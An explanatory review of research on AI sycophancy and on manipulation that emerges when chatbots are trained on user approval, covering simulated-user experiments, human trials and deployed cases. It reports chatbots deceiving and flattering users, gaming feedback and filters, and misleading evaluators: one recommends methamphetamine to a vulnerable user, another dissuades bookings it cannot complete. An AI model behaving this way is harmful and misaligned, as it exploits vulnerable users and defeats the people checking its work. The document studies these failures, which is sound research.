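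The trained chatbot gave opposite advice to users who differed only in their character traits. This is fairly good evidence of intent, if the test is whether a system adapts so as to keep influencing people. But when the researchers asked it to write out its reasoning before answering, it seldom described a plan to exploit anyone and almost always argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one test, the researchers wrote in the prompt that thousands of doctors were certain a user would die painfully if they took methamphetamine. The chatbot recommended it anyway, arguing that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". The training had never included written reasoning, so the distortion was a side effect of rewarding the answers. Searching this reasoning for stated bad intentions would have missed most of the manipulation.

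### Why safeguards and standard tests did not catch it

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, which helped little even when these made up three-quarters of it. They also had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot could train on them. The filter often reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. In booking assistance, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking instead. For example, it told someone who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles could be tiring. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiments, Carroll compared this to whack-a-mole, because removing each trick leaves the incentive in place.

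In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce harmful answers. This may be because slightly more indulgent answers still got better ratings among the conversations that passed, and the chatbot extended that pattern to answers the filter would have rejected. If so, even after removing every harmful example, a developer would still need to ensure that the ratings of the acceptable ones don't favour those closest to being harmful.

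Standard tests of sycophancy barely registered the change. One measures how far a model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user suggests an answer. The average shift was 14 percentage points before training and 13 for the chatbot trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users. The other measures whether a model praises a poem or an argument more when the user says they like it, and its results were nearly the same before and after training. Neither test includes a troubled person whose profile suggests that they will welcome bad advice, so neither triggered the behaviour. Detecting harm confined to a few users takes more targeted tests. Adding safety examples to the training made the harm harder to detect, because it improved the scores on both tests while leaving the harm in therapy talk largely intact.

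### Competing for customers, voters and followers

The researchers in these experiments designed simulated users to reward harmful answers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead gave simulated audiences ordinary choices between two sales pitches, two campaign statements or two social media posts. The title refers to competition that leaves everyone worse off.

The researchers trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote about real Amazon products, candidates for the US Congress and news articles, and were told to remain truthful. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different biographies, who each gave their thoughts on two of these texts and chose one. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model trained on the text that most of the audience chose and on its own reasoning for that text. In *text feedback*, the model also trained to predict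 what each audience member had thought about the two texts. GPT-4o then checked the trained models' new texts for several kinds of harm.

In elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. A 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing. On social media, a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

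The gains are percentage points above an even split in contests against the untrained model, while the harms are relative increases from rates that were often very low. The headline election figures combine different runs. The 4.9-point gain came from Llama trained with text feedback, while both harm figures came from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. Both sales figures come from Llama, but from different training methods. The run that gained 6.3 points increased misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent. The table below pairs each gain with the harm in the same run, for models trained with text feedback.

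| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Share of texts with each harm, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation 5.7% → 7.2%; populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%; populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
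| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%; harmful encouragement 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%; harmful encouragement 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm still rose in most cases. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's 14 per cent increase in misrepresentation amounts to only three or four more pitches in 1,024. Some of the errors were minor, such as giving a death toll of 80 when the article reported at least 78, or describing a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't name the material. Populist rhetoric is also a debatable measure of harm. El and Zou count it because it oversimplifies issues and divides people, though they accept that it can reflect genuine public feeling.

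Harm did not rise in every case. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell by 15 per cent with rejection fine-tuning and by 29 per cent with text feedback, although the posts became more popular. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of biographies. Populism and misrepresentation again increased, by averages of 19 and 18 per cent, but election disinformation did not change on average and harmful encouragement fell by about 6 per cent. Whether competition for approval rewards dishonesty therefore depends partly on who is judging.

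It is also unclear how much of the increase the competition caused. Qwen's sales pitches gained only 0.08 points from rejection fine-tuning, yet misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The rise may be due to chance, or to training a model on its own writing, regardless of which texts the audience picks. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) raises the possibility that repeated training of this general kind can gradually misalign a model even when the feedback is benign. In one experiment, the simulated users give only brief, general praise and accept refusals without objection. Training another copy of Qwen on randomly picked pitches would help to separate the effect of competition from that of the training itself.

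### Audiences that sort themselves by politics

The audiences in *Moloch's Bargain* judged both competitors, but real users often give feedback only on the product they have chosen, and different products may attract different people. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) studied how this could affect models' political answers. They based their simulated users on American survey data rather than having a language model play them.

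Researchers trained two copies of the same model, one on feedback from an audience that was 90 per cent Democratic and the other on feedback from one that was 90 per cent Republican. For each of 500 survey questions, the model wrote eight answers, and a simulated user preferred the answer most popular in their party to the least popular. The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. Averaged over five runs, the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 41 per cent of these questions differently, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12 per cent for Mistral-7B. In every run, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats. The Qwen copies still diverged on whole policy areas left out of training, but the copies of the other two models did so less consistently.

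Some of this divergence may be noise, because two copies trained on identical feedback would also differ a little. The design also exaggerates partisanship, because if 55 per cent of Democrats favour one answer and 45 per cent another, every simulated Democrat prefers the first. Gentler training produced much smaller differences, of about 3 per cent for Qwen and 4 per cent for Mistral. Törnberg and colleagues present the experiment as a stress test and don't claim it estimates what is happening to commercial chatbots.

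Pooling the two audiences' feedback largely prevented the split. In a small Qwen model, the two copies disagreed on 32 per cent of questions when each learned only from its own audience, 17 per cent when half the feedback came from the whole population, and 4 per cent when all of it did. More feedback from separate audiences widened the split. The copies disagreed on 21 per cent of questions with ten simulated users per question and 33 per cent with fifty, although the users' views were no more extreme.

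A simulation with 5,000 users and four models suggests how small initial differences between models could grow. The models attract slightly different users, whose feedback pushes the models further apart, which makes users sort themselves more. This happens only if users care enough about political fit and the models respond strongly enough to feedback. For plausible values based on the experiments, the differences sometimes grew and sometimes didn't. Nobody has yet shown that real users would notice the differences such training produces and switch models because of them.

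When the researchers trained models on balanced feedback that stated each user's party, Mistral learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of new questions. This resembles the way the therapy chatbot targeted vulnerable users, except that Mistral adapted to users' party rather than their gullibility.

Törnberg and colleagues measured divergence, which isn't necessarily harmful. In the coffee-rating experiment, serving groups separately made the worst-served group better off, and people who disagree about taxes might reasonably prefer different assistants. Divergence is more worrying if the answers concern facts, or if voters come to rely on sources that no longer give them common ground to argue from. Users' approval isn't enough to tell which of these applies, since each group may be happy with its own chatbot.

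### What simulated people can show

With simulated users, a researcher can change only the feedback and observe what a model learns from it. A comparable experiment on real people would expose addicts to a chatbot while it learned by trial and error what pleased them. But simulation results depend on what researchers decide the simulated users will reward. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations are unrealistic in having a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that always turn out pleasantly. Their experiments show that ordinary training is enough to produce targeted harm if a few users reward harmful validation and the chatbot can recognise them, but not how many such users there are.

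The experiments also largely fail to test whether longer horizons give a system more reason to change its users. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, but the training was unstable, so this is weak evidence of what a better method would find.

Another weakness is that the same kind of model often fills several roles. In most of these chatbot experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was both the trainee and the user. The trainee may find it easier to game ratings from a copy of itself than ratings from people, because the copy largely shares its preferences. In action advice, GPT-4o-mini both rated the answers as the user and judged whether they were harmful. If it fails to detect what is wrong with a piece of advice, it may rate the advice highly as a user and then pass it as a judge, and the measured harm will be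 too low. *Moloch's Bargain* has a milder version of the same problem, since the audience and the judge were both versions of GPT-4o. El and Zou compared the judge with human annotators on 100 texts. The judge and the annotators agreed on 18 out of 20 texts for most kinds of harm, but on only 16 out of 20 for encouragement of harmful behaviour.

Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026), which compares the two in conversations with personalised chatbots, reports that real users are less sycophantic than the models they talk to, while simulated users are more sycophantic than the models. Simulated users also seek a relationship with the chatbot from the start and keep doing so however it responds. These differences could bias the experiments in either direction. A user who goes along with everything is easy to mislead, but may also rate honest advice so highly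 that flattery would not be rated any higher.

Some systems, though, are trained on the approval of simulated users. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, built simulated users that rate each reply in a conversation. They found that these ratings worked as well for training chatbots as those of a separate judge, with less than half the computing power. A developer who trains a chatbot this way needs to know what the chatbot can learn from simulated approval, whether or not real users would have rated its replies the same way.

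The sales experiment provides the most direct evidence that these results carry over to people. El and Zou showed human participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the Llama model trained with text feedback and one from the untrained model, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent it had won with the simulated audience. They did not buy the products, so they had no chance to discover whether a description was wrong.

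## Experiments with human raters and users

Experiments with people can test whether human raters approve of the better answer, and whether people who get what they approve of end up better off. The second question is harder to measure, and researchers have relied mostly on self-reports.

### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful chatbots. The researchers described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using only these features correctly predicted which answer the labellers preferred in 71.3 per cent of comparisons that had not been used to fit it. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right in about 72 per cent. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently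 among the most predictive features.

This doesn't show that labellers rewarded flattery, because users are often right and agreeing with them is then the better answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the same comparisons, along with two newer collections, taking into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and ties were common. The largest margins in favour of validation often occurred where agreement was appropriate. It concludes that whether preference data rewards unwarranted agreement depends on the topic, the user and the instructions to labellers. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that preference models favoured agreeing with a false belief on only a minority of questions.

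Training on approval may also make a model's mistakes harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on two tasks where a computer could check the answers: QuALITY, which asks questions about long passages, and APPS, a set of programming problems. Evaluators recruited through universities and the freelancing site Upwork had three to ten minutes to judge each answer from a model before and after RLHF. RLHF raised the share of answers they accepted as correct, but not the share that were correct. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, evaluators accepted the wrong answer more often after RLHF, by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

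These evaluators were trying to find correct answers, so the experiment shows that their ratings failed to measure correctness, not that they preferred to be misled. More time would presumably have helped them, but ordinary users often spend less than three minutes on an answer and seldom have a passage or a set of tests to check it against.

People do notice some errors. In *But it sounded confident*, an experiment on medical advice from chatbots, participants trusted inaccurate advice about two points less than accurate advice. Neither their age nor how well they thought they understood health information made a detectable difference. Training on these ratings would have pushed the chatbot towards accuracy, at least at first. But ordinary errors may be easier to spot than errors that have survived training on approval.

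### Accuracy and approval in conversation

Users may find a chatbot more pleasant if it gives way when they argue with it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying polite, two others were instructed to flatter the user, one mildly and one strongly, and a baseline had no special instructions. All four did about equally well on a knowledge test. But when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with the right one 82 per cent of the time, the baseline 60 per cent, the mildly flattering version 45 per cent and the strongly flattering version 9 per cent.

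Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of these versions. They liked the objective version least, although it was the best at holding on to right answers. On five-point scales, they rated it below the baseline by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust.

Naveed and Fain's results don't establish that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no agreed right answers and the researchers measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. They also didn't vary tone separately from agreement, so people may have minded how the objective version expressed its disagreement. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, a registered trial, is better designed to test whether people prefer wrong answers. Its participants rate a chatbot's answers to multiple-choice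 questions, and the researchers vary whether participants learn the correct answers before rating.

### Flattery after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in all. The last was the one in which 800 people discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot. In the other two, participants imagined being in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's voters had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the voters. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they felt in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how the ratings of people who read the endorsing reply differed from the others'.

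| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, varying the reply's stated source | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

Some people who felt vindicated in the live chats may in fact have been in the right. The imagined dilemmas reduce this doubt, because a crowd of strangers had judged that the participant's side was not in the right. The effects were much smaller for real quarrels than for imagined ones. People know more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, and the researchers had steered them towards minor, ambiguous quarrels.

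The study came closest to measuring behaviour when participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Of those who got the disapproving reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who got the endorsing one. Even so, people trusted the source of the endorsing replies 6 to 9 per cent more.

Changing how people saw the adviser did little to protect them. Whether its tone was warm or machine-like had no detectable effect on their judgments. Participants rated a reply more highly if they thought a person had written it, but it swayed them no more than the same reply attributed to an AI. Those who considered the adviser objective were swayed more by endorsement than those who did not.

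*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a more direct remedy on 2,610 people, who all talked to the same flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner saying that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. A developer who measured only opinions of the chatbot would have misjudged the warnings' effect.

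### How much more chatbots affirm than people do

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 chatbots and reported that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes this as a relative increase, while a chart caption in The Decoder gives the gap in percentage points. On general requests for advice, humans affirmed the person's action 39 per cent of the time, and the chatbots' average excess was 48 per cent. The chatbots therefore affirmed it 58 per cent of the time if the excess is relative, or 87 per cent if it is in points.

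The researchers almost certainly meant percentage points. Their chart labels each chatbot with its difference from the human rate. It does the same for the Reddit posts where voters had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The human rate for those posts was zero by construction, so a relative increase would be meaningless. The chatbots sided with the poster on 51 per cent of them.

The rates cover only answers that explicitly took a side. A typical chatbot did so for 885 of the 3,027 general requests for advice, so an endorsement rate of 87 per cent does not mean that it endorsed the user in 87 per cent of all its answers.

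The human figures came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional advice columnists. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect but questioned their method. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's objection that the Reddit comments may not reflect real social life, where people flatter one another too. Meng added that a less flattering chatbot might seem less empathetic and so attract fewer users.

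Cheng and colleagues replied to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict because many users expect a chatbot to be similarly neutral. The results also held when paid online workers supplied the human judgments. They called it an open question whether a comparison with friends would widen or narrow the gap.

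The dispute affects the claim that chatbots flatter more than people do, but not the three experiments, which compared one AI reply with another. Those experiments had no neutral adviser, however, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as quiet approval.

### Three weeks with a flattering adviser

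Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a sycophantic adviser with a neutral one. They used GPT-4o, whose April 2025 update OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery. Because GPT-4o tends to affirm users without being told to, they had a second model remove validating language from the neutral version's answers.

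Three short studies came first. In the first, 228 people said they looked for understanding and reassurance much more from friends and family than from an AI, but wanted practical advice about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots. Those who used the flattering one found it better at giving understanding and reassurance than the other group found theirs, but no better at giving practical advice. In the third, 592 people did the same and then imagined discussing the problem with someone close to them. Those who had used the flattering chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood and felt less need to discuss the problem further.

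The main trial lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, chosen to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. Most of the suggested topics involved doing something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so flattery had a good opportunity to do harm.

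The flattering chatbot did best on the measures a developer would normally collect. People felt more understood by it, found its conversations more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to act on its advice. The longer-term results below are differences from the neutral chatbot in standard deviations, which express a gap relative to how much people normally vary.

| Outcome over three weeks | Flattering compared with neutral | Statistically significant |
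|---|---|---|
| Preference for advice from close people over the AI | 0.19 weaker | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with others | 0.03 less | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |

People who used the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. A randomly chosen user of the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the flattering one about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. One person would barely notice this difference, but it could matter across hundreds of millions of users if it lasted.

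The evidence for this effect is decent but not strong. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, and the result remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. But the plan listed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, and of the four primary outcomes, only the preference between AI and human advice changed. About 16 per cent of participants given a chatbot did not finish all the conversations, though the rate was similar for each version. The comparison also can't show whether the flattering chatbot lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

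Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes other people seem worse by comparison. Participants felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot but only 0.13 with the flattering one. This narrowing statistically accounted for about 41 per cent of the difference in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers measured the gap without manipulating it, so something else may have caused both the narrower gap and the difference in satisfaction.

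Whether this is a loss of welfare depends partly on the theory of welfare. On a hedonist view, people who enjoy the same company less are somewhat worse off, although the trial found no difference in participants' general mood between the chatbots. On an objective-list view that values friendship, the growing preference for the chatbot may be more worrying than the ratings, but participants were not spending less time with others after three weeks.

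PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average* reports on experiments by another group. In the first, 1,083 people discussed gun control with versions of GPT-4o that had been given different instructions. The inflated self-regard reported after a short political conversation did not clearly reappear after three weeks of personal advice, when the comparison was with a neutral adviser.

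Ibrahim and colleagues ran another test, with 1,099 people, that bears directly on the quarrel experiments. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had used the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who had used the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Cheng and Lee worked on both projects, so this was not an attempt by outside critics to discredit the quarrel experiments.

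One explanation is that much of the effect in the quarrel experiments came from the disapproving chatbot, which made people reconsider. If so, flattery did harm mainly by replacing useful criticism. But someone who doesn't blame a friend may still feel no need to apologise. Repeating the quarrel experiment with its original questions and a neutral chatbot would help test this explanation.

### Flattering advice and no advice

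Cheng and colleagues suggested that uncritical affirmation might leave people worse off than if they had never asked for advice. Testing this requires a comparison group that gets no advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with such a group, covering about 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investing money, estimating a tax bill and sharing three dollars with a stranger. In each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

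The ordinary chatbot, which the researchers instructed to resemble ChatGPT, was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised favoured the user's initial leaning. If flattery strengthens people's initial leanings, people who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart after talking to it. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent expected this divergence.

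Without a chatbot, the two groups' decisions differed by about one standard deviation. Talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by about a fifth. A more flattering version, with 77 per cent of its considerations on the user's side, left the gap about where it was without advice, so the flattery cancelled the advice's moderating effect.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that users take useful information from a chatbot and discount the slant they have come to expect. On this view, users discount too little when a chatbot is more flattering than usual. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moderated their decisions more than others did.

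A smaller gap between the groups is not always an improvement, because a chatbot could also narrow it by talking someone out of giving a stranger most of the money when they may have had good reasons for leaning that way. Tasks with a correct answer give clearer evidence of benefit. On these, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations over no advice, even though it was measurably sycophantic.

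These decisions differ from quarrels in ways that may explain the milder results. Most had little to do with the participant's self-image. The ordinary chatbot also still gave more than a third of its considerations to the other side, while the flattering replies in the quarrel experiments seldom mentioned the other person's point of view.

Flattery should do most damage where a person needs to hear evidence against their own view. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment on this with 557 people, using a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's rule-discovery task. In Wason's original, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Many guess that the numbers rise by two and then try only triples such as 8, 10, 12. These also fit the real rule, that the numbers get larger, so the person grows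 more confident without finding out that the guess is wrong. A chatbot that keeps supplying examples of what the user already believes has the same effect. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the experiment as evidence that AI use may strengthen this bias towards confirming examples.

In other tasks, flattery may make little difference. Naveed and Fain had 198 people draft two emails, one of them a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revise them after feedback from one of the four versions of their chatbot. The drafts improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and final quality did not differ detectably between versions. People who used the objective version added more words, but an AI grader did not score their emails higher. The emails were easy to write, so frank criticism may have had little to improve.

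### Which adviser people choose

Ibrahim and colleagues also asked 500 people to discuss a personal situation briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without telling them which was which. Each person then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering chatbot was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance.

People who chose the winning chatbot were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said its advice was the most objective. The vote therefore reflected how pleasant a few minutes of conversation had been as well as how good the advice was, and a question about objectivity might well have produced a different winner.

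But more flattery doesn't always win more approval. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, neither flattering version scored significantly better than the baseline, which already agreed with users often. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment liked the extra-flattering chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one, rating it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be chance. They cared more about which model they had, preferring GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o by 5.6 percentage points.

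These results suggest that approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of today's ordinary chatbots and then levels off. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models, including some released in 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and the imbalance had not grown since 2024. Developers who follow user approval may therefore have little reason to make chatbots flatter users either more or less than they do now.

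Approval may level off as flattery increases, because people notice when it is excessive. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment by Sun and Wang in which people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Some shifted towards the user's opinion, and some complimented the user. People could often sense when a chatbot was too ingratiating, particularly when it did both. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, agreement without compliments increased trust. A system optimised for approval could therefore learn to stop complimenting users while still agreeing with them.

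In the choice study, 227 of the 500 participants preferred a chatbot that did not flatter them. A developer who released only the most popular chatbot would give these people an adviser they liked less. Offering a choice of styles would serve them better but would do nothing for the other 273. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that this is unlikely to be enough without changes to the models themselves.

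## Ratings, usage and public votes in deployed chatbots

In spring 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The update reached all of them on 25 April, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later because it was too sycophantic.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

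OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training the model by reinforcement learning with a mixture of reward signals, which covered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This fits the earlier example of help and flattery, in which a model gains by flattering once approval has enough weight in the reward, although OpenAI doesn't give the actual weights.

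Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their ratings, choices between answers and usage with those for the existing one. These users seemed to like the new version. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand thought it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

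Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. The company narrowed many candidate updates to a handful and tested them on users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Both measures therefore favoured a version that OpenAI soon judged unfit to keep, and a second measure of approval is a poor check on the first if flattery raises both.

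How much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data is unknown. OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries go further, reporting that OpenAI's teams identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. Neither account reports the obvious test, which is to retrain the model without the thumbs data. Removing that data would not have changed the selection step after training, when OpenAI also used approval to choose HH from among the candidates.

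Users also helped correct the mistake, which is a real point in favour of listening to them. They complained loudly as soon as the update was out. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, two days after the release, the feedback and other early data had led OpenAI to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an older version. However, the people who complained were judging the chatbot's whole manner, while a thumbs-up mostly records whether someone liked an answer. Complaints also work best against flattery that is blatant enough to mock. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was itself sycophantic, and that OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

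The harm done by ChatGPT's flattery is harder to measure. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. The withdrawn update was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases, and a collection of cases can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis. The reporters also describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest ChatGPT users among 981 participants had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, but either way, heavy use is not a sign that someone is doing well.

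After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and would let its staff's judgement block a model even if the A/B tests looked good. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional beliefs, but some users found it cold. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

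### Which Claude conversations users approved of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how often people approve of conversations that may be bad for them, which the GPT-4o case doesn't show. They began with 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They looked for disempowerment potential, meaning a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A smaller Claude model first filtered out conversations where distortion was hardly possible, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. A conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. It had severe potential to distort value judgments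 if the user systematically left moral questions to Claude, and to distort actions if the user handed over many personal decisions.

The researchers also analysed a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They compared the thumbs-up rate for conversations with moderate or severe potential to the rate for the whole sample. They separately examined conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for them. The table combines these results with the first sample's rates of severe potential, from Anthropic's summary of the research.

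| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Approval, moderate or severe potential | Approval, signs that distortion happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

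The last column of the table is the most informative about approval. People who regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted knew something was wrong, and their ratings reflected this. People who had come to believe in a conspiracy with Claude's encouragement continued to approve, even though some had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of that belief. Waiting before asking for a rating would therefore help with regretted actions, but much less with false beliefs, because the person giving the rating still holds them.

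In most of these conversations, users asked Claude what they should do, whether they were in the wrong, or what to write, and usually accepted the answer without Claude pushing them towards anything. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by validating what they already thought. Anthropic concludes that users were not passively manipulated, and that reducing sycophancy would not be enough to solve the problem. A chatbot that never flattered anyone could still make people's decisions for them because they like it to.

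The higher approval ratings suggest, but don't prove, that users prefer disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues could not know how the same users would have rated a different answer, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, which counts against the explanation that flagged conversations were about subjects where ratings are generally higher.

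The classification also depends partly on the user's behaviour. A conversation can count as distorting value judgments because the user keeps treating Claude as the authority on right and wrong. Someone who trusts Claude that much will probably give it a thumbs-up whatever it answers, so part of the link with approval may come from how the researchers defined their categories.

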